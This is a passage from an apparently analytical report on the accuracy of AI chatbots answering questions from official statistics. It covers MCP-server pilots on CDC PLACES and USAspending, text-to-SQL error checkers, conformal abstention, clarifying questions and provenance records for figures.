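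When PLACES questions asked for a number, ChatGPT answered incorrectly in 73 percent of trials, while Gemini declined to answer in 63 percent. Neither model got any of the USAspending numbers right. Both did far better on questions about methods, such as how PLACES makes its estimates or how a prime award differs from a subaward. For PLACES, ChatGPT answered 93 percent of these correctly and Gemini 88 percent. Both models answered all of the USAspending methods questions correctly.

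The Urban Institute's test found a similar gap between definitions and figures. The gap makes the wrong numbers more dangerous, because someone who gets a good explanation of PLACES, with a link to CDC's website, has some reason to trust the percentage that follows.

Many of ChatGPT's errors came from the mix-up of release year and survey year that led both models to use the 2022 release for 2022 data. The two dates are two years apart for most measures because CDC has to wait for census data before it can model the county estimates. The mistake was easy to make because a page for developers stated that the 2023 release used 2021 data for 29 measures but did not explain that a similar lag applies to every release, and CDC's methodology page and FAQ did not mention it. In related work by a contractor on another federal project, America's DataHub Consortium's *AI-Ready Data Products to Facilitate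 Discovery and Use* reports that commercial AI tools struggle with revised series and recommends storing both the period a figure describes and the time it was recorded.

### Seven ways to ask

The team then tested whether better prompts would help. On 28 July 2025 it gave GPT-4.1 six questions about each dataset, each in seven forms:

| Form of the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Mostly wrong, often based on third-party websites |
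| With a request to cite sources | Mostly wrong, often based on third-party websites |
| With a request to cite and justify the sources | Little or no improvement |
| With the dataset's name | Little or no improvement |
| A request to write the API query | Seldom a valid query |
| The same, with a link to the API's documentation | Wrong details for PLACES, closer for USAspending |
| With the API's response pasted in | Correct |

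Without the pasted response, the reported accuracy was 4.2 percent, which is consistent with two correct answers to the 48 prompts in the first four forms. Only 17 percent of the API queries were valid, which is consistent with four out of 24. The model did not choose better sources when asked to explain its choice.

Mendoza and colleagues draw too sharp a distinction when they conclude that models interpret data well but can't retrieve it. In the last form of the prompt, somebody had already chosen the year, place and measure, so the model only had to find a number in a short record. The failed queries for PLACES often went to the right address with the wrong parameters, and choosing those parameters requires interpreting the question. A data service removes this difficulty only if the people who build it have made most of those choices beforehand.

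### Claude with the servers connected

On 1 August 2025, the team switched to Claude Sonnet 4, which it describes as the only model that could use MCP servers at the time. The team built one server for each dataset. The PLACES server was straightforward to build because the platform has a regular structure. USAspending has more than a hundred endpoints (addresses that each answer a different kind of request), and the team covered 12 of them.

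For PLACES, the team wrote ten new questions. Without the server, Claude did not try to answer any of them and instead explained how to find the data. With the server, it answered all ten correctly.

For USAspending, the team reused its 22 questions, 19 of which the tools covered. Without the server, Claude failed on 15 of the 22, usually because pages would not load. It did best on questions about method, which it could answer from ordinary web pages. With the server, it answered 17 of the 19 covered questions correctly (89.5 percent). Of the other two, one failed because an endpoint was out of service and one was partly correct. Seven of the 19 questions were about method, so the server helped mostly on the remaining 12.

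The team also tried one USAspending question on an AI agent that operates a web browser. The agent loaded the pages but set the wrong filters, and it gave a wrong answer after more than 16 minutes. Claude with the server answered correctly in about a minute.

### Questions the tools did not cover

The other three USAspending questions needed endpoints that the team had left out. On these, Claude with the server often misused other tools and gave a wrong answer, while Claude without it generally declined to answer.

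One of the three questions was how much the Department of Education committed in direct payments to individuals in the 2020 fiscal year. The correct answer is $29.59 billion. The server had a tool that lists the amounts committed by each part of a department. A model that added these up would get a total from the official source, but the total would be wrong because it would include grants and contracts. The reply would look like a correct one, so the user would have no reason to doubt it.

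This result matters more for a public service than the 89.5 percent. If, for example, half of the public's questions fell outside the tools' scope, and the model answered 90 percent of the covered questions correctly and 80 percent of the others incorrectly, it would get 45 of every 100 questions right and 45 wrong (5 covered and 40 not). Without the server, the model would decline most of these questions, which is less useful but also less harmful.

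In preliminary trials, ChatGPT declined 22 percent of the questions that asked for a number and Gemini declined 80 percent, while Claude with the servers declined in only 3.4 percent of trials. Because the models differ, these figures can't isolate the effect of the servers. Comparing Claude with and without the servers gives better evidence, but three questions are too few to measure how often the effect occurs.

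Mendoza and colleagues blame their unfinished server, not the protocol. But people will always ask about things that a server does not cover, and adding tools causes problems too. *Querying Structured Data Through Natural Language Using Language Models* (2026) argues that one server can offer dozens of tools, whose descriptions take up tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) before the model gets to the question. The model then chooses tools badly, and errors accumulate when a question needs several calls. If each call were right 97 percent of the time, five calls would all be right only 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵). Stressing these problems helps the paper's case for its own rival system, which covers a narrow subject. But Mendoza and colleagues also recommend a few capable tools over one for every endpoint.

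They suggest ways to make the model decline, such as instructions about the limits of each tool, but they did not test any.

### How far to trust the pilot's figures

The pilot's main result is a rise in accuracy from 18 to 95 percent. Both figures seem to be simple averages of the scores on the two datasets. With the servers, Claude scored 100 percent on PLACES and 89.5 percent on USAspending, an average of 94.75 percent. Without them, it scored 0 percent on PLACES and answered 7 of 19 USAspending questions correctly, an average of 18.4 percent. Weighting every covered question equally gives 27 of 29 correct, or 93 percent, with the servers. If Claude got all three uncovered questions wrong, the figure would be 27 of 32, or 84 percent.

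Other published versions of the result are misleading. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) wrote in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* that the servers had improved accuracy "by 95%", when accuracy had risen to 95 percent. FedScoop compared the 95 percent with the scores of ChatGPT and Gemini, 0 percent on USAspending and 2.1 percent on PLACES, although the 95 percent came from Claude. The 2.1 percent is also doubtful, because elsewhere the report gives 5 percent for ChatGPT and 0 percent for Gemini, which average 2.5 percent. The report also describes the 4.2 percent from the prompting round as a boost, though that is lower than ChatGPT's 5 percent.

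The number of trials is also uncertain. The method description gives ten for each question with Claude, but the chart of the PLACES results shows five. Repeated trials don't make up for a small set of questions. A server that failed on one question in four would still pass all ten PLACES questions about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰). The same team also wrote the questions and built the tools.

Some of the team's reference answers are wrong or debatable, as are some in BIRD and Spider 2.0. One question from July was which Florida county has the most adults with depression. The reference answer gives Bradford County with 5,110 and, on an age-adjusted basis, Putnam County with 14,934. But another reference answer puts 193,043 adults with asthma in Miami-Dade County, or 9.0 percent of its adults, which implies an adult population of about 2.14 million. Miami-Dade would have fewer than 14,934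 adults with depression only if its rate were below 0.7 percent. The team apparently misread the question and looked up the counties with the highest rates, without noting the change.

The team also asked whether physical or mental distress was more common in one ZIP code in 2019. The reference answer is physical distress, at 12.2 percent against 12.0 percent for mental distress, but a gap that small between modelled estimates for a ZIP code is probably within the margin of error. For a similar comparison of diabetes in two counties, the July reference answer was that the intervals were too wide to tell. A statistician could therefore reject a reply that Claude's graders marked correct in August.

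The perfect score on PLACES also does not reflect the hard choice between crude and age-adjusted rates. In West Lafayette, Indiana, 26.5 percent of adults lacked social support in 2022 by the crude measure and 22.3 percent by the age-adjusted one. The question did not specify a measure and the reference answer lists both, so Claude did not have to decide which figure the user needed.

Despite these faults, the difference between no PLACES answers and ten correct ones is too large to be an accident, and both sides of the comparison used the same model. The pilot is good evidence that a connected model can fetch specified figures, but weak evidence of how accurately it would answer the public's questions. Mendoza seems to hold a similar view. *Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data* (2026), the National Institute of Statistical Sciences' summary of the January event, reports that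 Mendoza called for further evaluation of accuracy, user behaviour and the effects of adoption.

### The right figure from the wrong series

The IMF's promise of the exact figure every time applies to the database, but a query can still return an exact figure from the wrong series. The IMF's codes for government debt as a share of GDP are `GGXWDG_NGDP` for gross debt and `GGXWDN_NGDP` for net debt. In Tebrake's example, the two figures differ by almost 26 percentage points, although their codes differ by only one letter. A user who asks about "debt" and receives the lower figure has an exact published number that may answer a different question.

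The same risk applies to older releases of a dataset. An unofficial server for IMF data, *imf-mcp-server*, leaves historical snapshots out of its list of datasets unless the model requests them. This default is sensible for people who want current figures. But someone checking last year's newspaper story about an IMF forecast needs the old release, and a model that missed the option could wrongly conclude that the newspaper made a mistake.

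The best reply to this objection is that the design makes errors easier to trace. An invented percentage has no source, but a figure from the wrong series can come with the name of its series, dataset and period. A user who wanted gross debt can then see that the figure is for net debt and ask again. StatGPT's developers intend every data reply to cite its source. The IMF also wants agencies to publish richer metadata so that a query can identify a series unambiguously.

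This works well for an economist, but a user who has never heard of net debt will not notice anything wrong, and the official citation may make the number more convincing. The IMF's summary of its paper does not report how often this happens with StatGPT. BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility* reports that more than 100 representatives of organisations that sponsor SDMX evaluated the system on eight public datasets. Unlike most of the public, these representatives tend to ask for a series by its proper name.

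### A chatbot with 100 percent accuracy

A US project makes a claim much like the IMF's. America's DataHub Consortium, a public-private partnership, ran a pilot for the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. According to the consortium's project brief, *Data Access Alternatives* (2024), a chatbot should answer questions from public federal statistics and improve on using a search engine or emailing agency staff. The consortium awarded the work to the data company BrightQuery in August 2024 for $1.41 million. Google and the research firm Westat were among its partners.

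BrightQuery's team began with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant material and gives it to the model before it replies. The system builds on the open-source software behind Google's Data Commons, a collection of public statistics. BrightQuery also compared a conversational chatbot with one that works from statistical reports. According to America's DataHub Consortium, BrightQuery thinks the reports offer more certainty and the conversation is more engaging.

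*AI Chatbot*, a February 2026 infographic from America's DataHub Consortium, reports that combining language models with large-scale data storage and retrieval produced a tool with "100% accuracy on statistical data return". It doesn't give the number of questions, the model or the rule for marking an answer correct. The project aimed partly to measure accuracy, so the team may well have run a proper test, but without these details the figure can't be compared with the pilot's 95 percent or with any benchmark.

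The phrase "statistical data return" suggests a narrow meaning, perhaps that the figure in the reply always matched the figure in the database, much as Claude's figures did in Webb's test. A system could achieve that and still choose the wrong survey, year or group of people. On a related project, BrightQuery warned that an MCP server aids access but can't replace good metadata and documentation.

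### A later test on European data

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (September 2026) used data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, to measure how often a request runs but returns the wrong statistic. Its agents wrote and ran their own programs, which leaves more room for error than StatGPT's fixed steps.

| What the agent had | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
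| No official metadata | 27.8% |
| Official metadata | 51.1% |
| Metadata and up to three attempts, with error messages | 76.7% |
| Metadata and up to three attempts, without error messages | 76.7% |

Metadata almost eliminated errors from wrong filters, such as a code for the wrong region or age group, which supports the IMF's case for better metadata. The extra attempts helped just as much when the agent received no information about why its program had failed, perhaps because many failures were random and unlikely to recur.

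More attempts can't do much about answers that run but are wrong, because the agent gets no signal to try again. Even in the best condition, one in five of the answers that ran was wrong. The table's percentages are consistent with 90 answers per condition, 69 of them correct in the best one. If those counts are right, about 17 of the 21 failures there gave the user a wrong number, and only about four gave no number.

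Scoring also affected the results here. The same system scored more than twenty points lower when the instructions did not fully specify the form of the answer, and a statistical test comparing conditions gave the opposite result. Lageweg and colleagues had a similar problem when correct Dutch figures were marked wrong because the answers lacked extra columns.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Digital Corps questions on newer models. The Eurostat study is a better guide to the current risk, but it doesn't test what happens when the requested statistic doesn't exist.

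### Most users will not connect a server

An MCP server helps only people whose chatbot is connected to it. In 2025, a user had to know that MCP existed, find a suitable server, often download and run its code, and change the settings of an AI application. Mendoza and colleagues considered this feasible for technical users but impractical for the general public. In their own test, they ran a desktop application and the server on the same computer.

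Some of these barriers are gone. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot now support the protocol, and agencies can run servers on their own computers, so users don't have to install them. But when the Census Bureau published a server, users still had to follow instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub to connect it, and it did not yet cover all of the Bureau's data. Luke Keller, the Bureau's chief innovation officer, told the January event that MCP was "one of many answers". Until chatbot companies connect official servers by default, most users' experience will be closer to the results for ChatGPT and Gemini without a server than to Claude's 95 percent, although newer models are probably better at searching the web.

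A connected chatbot must also recognise when to use the server. Every question in the August test named its source, with a phrase such as "According to the CDC PLACES dataset". Few people have heard of PLACES, and if someone asks how many adults in Worcester County sleep badly without naming a source, the chatbot might answer from a news article instead of using the server.

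## Checking an answer before it is given

A live service has no reference query to compare its answers with, so it can only look for signs of error, such as an empty result or a second model that disagrees. It can then repair the query, ask the user a question or decline to answer. Every such check misses some wrong answers and blocks some right ones.

Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a checker stops 70 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones:

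| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Stopped | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Given to users | 72 | 6 | 78 |

Of the 78 answers that go out, 6 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20 percent to 7.7 percent. At a million questions a day, users would still get 60,000 wrong answers, down from 200,000. Another 220,000 questions would go unanswered, although the system had the right figure for 80,000 of them. If staff spent five minutes on each stopped question, they would need more than 18,000 hours a day, so nearly all of them would have to end in a refusal or another automatic step.

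In general, if a system is right with probability *a*, and the checker stops a share *d* of wrong answers and a share *f* of right ones, then:

share of wrong answers among those given = (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) + *a*(1 − *f*)]

If a system that is right 95 percent of the time used the same checker, only 1.7 percent of the answers it gave would be wrong. But about 73 percent of the answers the checker stopped would have been right, and that share rises as the system becomes more accurate.

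### What the database can reveal

The simplest checks need no second model. A program can test whether a result is empty, whether a join links columns that the schema doesn't connect, and whether a value is possible. A percentage above 100 is impossible, and so is a total for some schools that exceeds the total for all schools. Checking totals this way would catch the query that counted pupils once per grant and returned 1,300 pupils for two schools that have 800. No range check would catch 19.85, the meaningless blend of the raw and age-adjusted rates for Wayne County, because it lies between two correct figures.

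*SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combines nine database checks with five that use a language model. In one example, the question is how many women were among the clients who opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The right answer is 26, but the generated query returned 0. It searched for "jesenik" without the capital letter and for the gender "Female" where the database has "F". It also matched client numbers to account numbers, which identify different things. A program can find the first two mistakes by running each condition on its own and noticing that no rows match. With those corrected, the query returns 23, which is wrong but looks plausible. Finding the remaining mistake requires comparing the join with the links in the schema.

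These are some of the signals and their results on queries from CHESS, the most accurate of the four text-to-SQL systems in the test:

| Signal | What triggers it | Share of its alarms that were right | Share of all wrong queries it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal result | The result is empty, or a column holds only zeros or blanks | 98% | 13% |
| Empty condition | One filter matches no rows on its own | 81% | 11% |
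| Unneeded tables | The query joins more tables than the question requires | 55% | 9% |
| Ambiguous value | The value also appears in a column that seems to fit the question better | 39% | 6% |
| Model review | A model judges that the query doesn't answer the question | 50% | 16% |

An empty result is such a reliable sign of a wrong query here probably because nearly every BIRD question has an answer. The public also asks for things that don't exist. For example, a correct query for Dutch cities with more inhabitants than Amsterdam returns nothing, and this check would flag it as wrong.

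SQLens treats each signal as a vote that the query is wrong. Three extra rules vote that it is right, for example when no signal has fired. A statistical model then estimates how reliable each vote is from how the votes agree with one another, without needing to be given the correct answers. A classifier trained on these estimates makes the final decision.

Gong and colleagues tested this on BIRD's public development questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the queries in all four systems. As a baseline, they asked the same model whether each query was correct.

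| System | Wrong queries caught by asking the model | Wrong queries caught by SQLens | SQLens alarms that were right | Queries SQLens fixed | Queries SQLens broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 10% | 49% | 58% | 66 | 16 |
| DIN-SQL | 43% | 76% | 82% | 303 | 20 |
| MAC-SQL | 8% | 45% | 63% | 78 | 18 |
| CHESS | 16% | 45% | 53% | 40 | 12 |

Claude usually approved its own work. SQLens caught far more errors, but it is a much weaker checker than the one in the opening example. Of every 100 CHESS queries that ran, 32 were wrong. SQLens would flag 27 of the 100, of which 14 were wrong and 13 right. If a service withheld those 27, 18 of the remaining 73 answers would be wrong, or 24 percent. On the older Spider benchmark, only 36 percent of the MAC-SQL queries that SQLens flagged were wrong.

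To correct a query, SQLens prompts the model to fix the most serious error, reruns the checks and repeats. A model then chooses between the original and revised queries. This raised the accuracy of CHESS from 67.9 to 69.7 percent. With the basic prompt, simply telling the model to debug the query fixed 22 queries and broke 21. SQLens needs about five model calls and up to 30 seconds per question, and is intended for debugging after the fact rather than for live conversations.

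All these rates are approximate, because the team judged correctness by BIRD's reference queries, many of which are faulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also long out of date, and mistakes by better systems seem harder to detect. Abnormal results revealed 37 percent of the wrong queries from DIN-SQL, the weakest system, but only 13 percent of those from CHESS.

### Reviewers and repeated queries

A service can also have a different model review the query, or have the same model write several queries and check whether their results agree. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared such methods on BIRD and Spider using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

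Agreement and other signals from the model's own output reached about 0.61 to 0.68, a single reviewing model reached 0.72 to 0.78, and a panel of reviewers from two providers reached about 0.82. To see what these numbers mean in practice, assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and set each checker to stop 10 percent of right answers. For a system that is right 80 percent of the time, the results would be roughly:

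| Checker | AUROC | Wrong answers stopped | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among queries | 0.65 | 23% | 18% |
| One reviewing model | 0.75 | 37% | 15% |
| Panel of reviewers | 0.82 | 50% | 12% |
| The checker in the opening example | 0.90 | 70% | 8% |

So even the panel falls well short of the opening example. The ranking of the methods isn't settled either. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) cites a study in which agreement did best among the methods that use only a model's output, but cautions that results from different models, prompts and labels are hard to compare.

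Checking for agreement can miss errors because a model can make the same mistake every time. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write four queries for each question, 61.95 percent of the queries passed, and at least one of the four passed for 72.57 percent of the questions. If failures were independent and equally likely on every question, all four queries would fail on only about 2 percent of the questions (0.38⁴). All four failed on 27 percent, in some cases probably because of faulty references.

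A strong model may also give the same answer so often that agreement reveals little about whether the answer is right. In a pilot on Spider, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, drew 20 queries for each of 500 questions from a specialised text-to-SQL model. All 20 queries returned the same result for 465 of the questions, so agreement couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones for those questions. Reviewers from different providers have an advantage here because, as Richardson found, they make different errors.

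### Turning a score into a guarantee

A confidence score doesn't tell a service where to draw the line between answering and refusing. Conformal abstention draws it in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Liu and colleagues studied a simple version:

1. For each question, the model writes 50 queries. The system runs them, groups those that return the same result and takes its answer from the largest group. The score is that group's share of the usable queries.
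2. The operator collects a calibration set of *n* questions like those that users will ask, and labels the system's answer to each as right or wrong.
3. For each possible threshold, the operator counts *k*, the number of calibration questions that the system would answer and get wrong. The operator then picks the lowest threshold for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable risk.
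4. The system answers a new question only if its score reaches the threshold.

The guarantee is then:

P(the system answers and is wrong) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the new question, which the formula counts as a wrong answer to be safe. In this invented example, *n* is 99 and α is 0.10, so the system may get at most nine calibration questions wrong:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers (*k*) | (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) |
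|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 20 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 14 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 78 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 4 | 0.05 |

The operator would choose 0.7. The guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so the error rate among the answers users see could exceed 10 percent. Here 9 of the 78 answers given are wrong, or 11.5 percent.

The proof requires that raising the threshold never adds wrong answers, which holds because a higher threshold only removes answers. It also requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new ones come from the same mix, as if shuffled together. A service that calibrated on questions about unemployment would have no guarantee if people began asking about small towns after a new census release. Because the guarantee holds only on average, a system could meet it with almost no errors on national figures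 and many on local ones.

If the score is weak, the only safe threshold may be one that makes the system refuse nearly everything. Liu and colleagues report that a related certificate in Richardson's study worked only at the loosest risk level tried.

### Whose labels count as right

The guarantee also depends on the labels in step 2. Liu and colleagues tested it with labels from a benchmark, using 508 Spider questions and four text-to-SQL models. They set α at 0.10, then repeatedly calibrated on a random half of the questions and measured the error rate on the other half.

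Answers were judged in three ways. The usual way is execution accuracy on the benchmark's own database. A stricter test also requires the query to match the reference query on 651 additional databases, between 24 and 59 for each schema. For two of the models, two SQL experts also judged all 1,028 distinct answers without seeing the reference query or the score. The table gives the share of all questions that the certified system answered wrongly under each standard.

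| Model | Benchmark's own database | Stricter test | SQL experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYanSQL (32B) | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL (32B) | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

Both systems were certified to answer at most 10% of questions wrongly. They met this limit when judged by the labels used for calibration, but the experts' judgments put their error rates at 20% and 17.2%. Although the experts left some questions undecided, the error rates exceeded the limit by at least 6 percentage points however those questions were counted.

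The stricter test lets fewer wrong queries pass by chance, but it still makes errors. For the two models, the experts judged 17.7 and 15.1 percent of the answers it accepted to be wrong, and only 36.8 and 36.3 percent of those it rejected. It understated the risk for one model and overstated it for the other, so a stricter automatic test isn't necessarily cautious.

To find out why the stricter test rejected so many good answers, the team had an AI reviewer, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, sort all 2,779 rejections from the four models:

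| Reason for the rejection, according to the AI reviewer | Share |
|---|---|
| The answer was wrong | 35.0% |
| The reference query was probably faulty | 31.9% |
| The question left the disputed point open | 26.0% |
| The queries differed only on unrealistic test data | 5.8% |
| The results held the same information in another form | 1.3% |

The reviewer suspected faulty reference queries in 73 of the 508 questions. Two experts then examined these queries along with 80 others for comparison. They found faults in 40 of the 73 suspected queries (54.8 percent), in 8 of 40 from questions where the test had rejected answers for other reasons, and in 3 of 40 from questions with no rejections. Weighted by group size, these results suggest that about 17.5 percent of all reference queries are faulty.

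One of the faulty queries is meant to answer "Which model saves the most gasoline?" The database stores fuel economy as text, so sorting the column puts "9" above "46.6", the same problem as with the lap times in BIRD. The reference query returns Citroen. A model's query converted the text to numbers and returned Mazda, which the benchmark counted as wrong. Another reference query searches for a student using "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case, but the database stores the names in capitals, so the query returns no rows. An empty-result check of the kind SQLens uses would have caught this error, and running such checks over a calibration set is an easy way to start cleaning it.

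The study is limited to four models, all derived from the Qwen family, and to questions from one benchmark. Another limit is that the experts who examined the reference queries work in the same laboratory as the researchers and knew the hypothesis. Other experts judged the 1,028 answers and agreed with each other on whether an answer was right 97.9 percent of the time.

A statistical office that wants a meaningful guarantee would therefore need its own specialists to label answers to its own users' questions. That may be harder than judging answers to Spider's questions, because a specialist would have to decide, for example, whether someone asking about food insecurity in Wayne County needed the crude or the age-adjusted rate.

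### Asking the user

When a question has several sensible readings, often only the user can say which one they meant. But a service that asked every time would soon annoy people. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) propose asking only when the choice of reading changes the answer.

In the AskWise example, a user asks for total revenue. Three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order has no amount on record. SQL skips the blank, so the total is $100 whether or not pending orders count. If the missing amount is really $50, the total is $150 with pending orders and $100 without them, so the system has to ask which the user meant. If the amount is zero, the total is $100 either way and there is no need to ask. AskWise runs each interpretation of the question on each plausible version of the data. It asks about a choice only if changing that choice alone changes the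 result, and stops when all remaining combinations give the same result.

In 1,920 runs of 120 simulated sales tasks, a policy of running one interpretation of the question and returning its result gave 580 wrong answers. Asking the user about every choice gave no wrong answers but took four questions per run, 79 percent of them irrelevant. AskWise also gave no wrong answers and asked fewer than one question per run on average. It was almost certain to succeed in this test, because the correct interpretation was always among the 16 combinations of choices it considered and the simulated user always answered truthfully.

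In another benchmark, Liang and colleagues could test 1,206 pairs of competing queries by swapping two values in a column. In 424 of those pairs, the queries agreed before the swap and disagreed after it. Two readings of a question about unemployment could likewise give the same figure this month and different figures after a revision, so a service can't permanently classify an ambiguity as harmless.

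Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured how much asking clarifying questions helps Claude Opus 4.8. They selected 171 deliberately vague requests from BIRD-Interact that the model could solve when given all the missing information. The model got 22.8 percent right without asking anything and 74.3 percent right when it could question a simulated user.

Even so, it stopped asking too early, covering 2.6 of the average 3.6 ambiguities in a request. When the researchers told it how many questions to ask, accuracy rose from 64.9 percent with two questions to 88.9 percent with ten, but about half of the ten were unimportant or impossible for the user to answer. When told to plan its questions first, the model planned 4.1 on average but asked only 3.3. The researchers' remedy, PlanPool, keeps the planned questions in a list outside the conversation and blocks the final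 query until the model has asked or deliberately dropped each one.

| Method, 171 requests | Accuracy | Questions asked | Wrong answers with an ambiguity never raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides freely | 74.3% | 2.3 | 17.0% |
| Instruction to plan | 79.5% | 3.3 | 10.5% |
| PlanPool | 81.3% | 4.2 | 8.2% |

Li and colleagues call the errors in the last column silent failures. On a second set of 225 requests, PlanPool cut them from 19.1 to 8.4 percent, but accuracy stayed at 67.1 percent. Users therefore received wrong answers just as often, and more of those answers came after the model had asked about everything it should have.

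The simulated user could also answer any question that the task description covered, but most real people can't say whether they want an age-adjusted rate. A chatbot would do better to ask whether they want to know how many people need help or how the county compares with others, and then choose the rate itself.

### Refusing by design

A system can also avoid estimating its confidence. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a design from a system that Wu led at Apple between 2021 and 2024. The language model may only interpret the request, ask for missing details and word the reply. An ordinary program matches the completed request to a fixed list of question types and turns it into a query, always in the same way. Before the program computes anything, the user reads a plain statement of the question and confirms it. If the request fits no type on the list, the system declines to answer.

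Wu calls this structural abstention, as opposed to statistical abstention, in which a system produces an answer and then estimates whether to trust it. A system using structural abstention, limited to what the federal spending pilot's tools covered, would have found no entry for the Department of Education's direct payments and reported that.

This design limits coverage because the system refuses every question that nobody anticipated, even easy ones. Confirmation also works only if the user understands the statement, and somebody who doesn't know that net debt differs from gross debt may approve the wrong one. Wu gives no accuracy or usage figures because of confidentiality, so the only support for the design is the reasoning behind it.

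A much less demanding option, which Mendoza and colleagues suggested but didn't test, is to tell the model when not to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) gives some support for this. A system prompt describing situations in which a model should not answer made models abstain more often, without significantly reducing their answers to questions they should answer. However, those models worked without tools or data, and a similar instruction did not stop DeepSeek-V3 from guessing birthdays.

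### Weighing refusals against errors

Whether a checker is worth having depends on *c*, the number of times worse it is to give a wrong answer than to withhold a right one. The checker in the opening example stops 14 wrong answers and 8 right ones, so it is worth having if 14*c* is greater than 8, or *c* is above 0.57. SQLens on CHESS stops 14 wrong answers and 13 right ones, so *c* must be above about 0.9. For a system that is right 95 percent of the time, the opening checker stops 3.5 wrong answers and 9.5 right ones, so *c* must be above 2.7.

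Official figures probably meet all of these conditions in many cases. A person who gets no answer can look the figure up, while a wrong inflation rate can end up in a news story, a rent calculation or another chatbot's search results. The harm from an error depends on the question, though, and a pupil who wants a rough population figure loses little if it is a year out of date. A service could set a stricter threshold for figures that affect contracts or benefits than for figures people ask about out of curiosity.

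A chatbot can also make a refusal more useful by linking to the right page, as Claude did for the UK's growth rates. If it has found the right table but can't choose between two measures, it could show both and briefly explain what each one means. For Wayne County, the explanation would take one sentence.

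## Tracing a figure back to its source

Some wrong answers will pass any check that a service can run, so someone has to notice the error. That is much easier if they can trace the number on the screen back to the official table. Provenance is the record of where a figure came from and what people or programs did to it.

### A record for one figure

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a paper from the World Bank, prints the log of a chatbot that was asked how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The chatbot fetched the figure through an MCP server and replied 5.69 percent. The log contains most of a provenance record:

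| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Publisher | World Bank |
| Dataset | World Development Indicators |
| Series | GDP growth (annual %), `NY.GDP.MKTP.KD.ZG` |
| Place | Philippines, `PHL` |
| Reference period | 2024 |
| Vintage | Not recorded |
| Query | `get_wdi_data`, with the series, place and year above |
| Value returned | 5.69201612823412 |
| Calculation afterwards | Rounding to two decimal places |
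| Figure displayed | 5.69% |

The series, place and year are the query's filters, and anyone with access to the tool could rerun the query. But the World Bank updates this database, so the query may return a different number next year. Without the vintage, someone checking the answer later couldn't tell whether the chatbot had misquoted the figure or the World Bank had revised it. Solatorio's format has a place for the dataset's version, but the demonstration doesn't use it.

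The publisher's name also gives only part of a figure's history. The World Bank compiles growth rates from national accounts that each country's statistical agency produces, so a fuller record would name both bodies. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* argues that systems should show who produced a figure and, where possible, fetch it from that producer rather than from an aggregator. In a paper to the UN Statistical Commission, the World Bank points out that open licences let anyone republish official data without detailed metadata, so part of the record may be missing before a chatbot finds the number.

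### Links and records

A number may not come from the source linked beside it, as with the answers that linked to PLACES. *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, a World Bank blog post by Solatorio, warns that such links create a false sense of credibility.

A link to the correct source may still not help much. A reader who follows one to the front page of the World Development Indicators, for example, still has to find the right series, country and year. With a provenance record, the reader can repeat the retrieval and compare the results. A link is nearly as useful if it leads to the query itself, such as an API address that contains the codes for the series, country and year.

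### Which rows, and how they combined

A record like the one for the Philippines is enough when the chatbot looks up a single published value. If it calculates a figure from many rows, the reader also needs to know which rows it used. Database researchers have several names for this information, and *Efficient Computation of Provenance for Query Result Exploration* defines four of them.

The two schools from the discussion of joins make a convenient example. School A has 500 pupils and two grants, and school B has 300 pupils and one grant. Label the schools' rows *a* and *b*, and the grants' rows *g₁*, *g₂* and *g₃*. In the result of the faulty join, school A has this provenance:

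| Type | What it records | School A |
|---|---|---|
| Which-provenance, or lineage | The rows used | *a*, *g₁*, *g₂* |
| Why-provenance | The rows used in each separate way of reaching the result | {*a*, *g₁*} and {*a*, *g₂*} |
| How-provenance | How the rows combined | *a*·*g₁* + *a*·*g₂* |
| Where-provenance | The cell that supplied a copied value | The pupils column of row *a* |

These definitions come from *Efficient Computation of Provenance for Query Result Exploration* (2019). In the notation of *Query By Provenance* (2016), a dot between two rows means the query used them together, and a plus sign between two combinations means either one would have produced the result.

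*Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) explains that replacing each label in a how-provenance expression with the number of copies of that row gives the number of copies in the result. Each row here appears once in its own table, so school A's expression becomes 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, and school B's, *b*·*g₃*, becomes 1×1 = 1. The faulty query therefore counts school A's pupils twice and returns 2×500 + 1×300 = 1,300. The expression can also show what depends on a single record. If the first grant turned out to be a clerical error, setting *g₁* to 0 would give 1, so school A would still belong in the answer.

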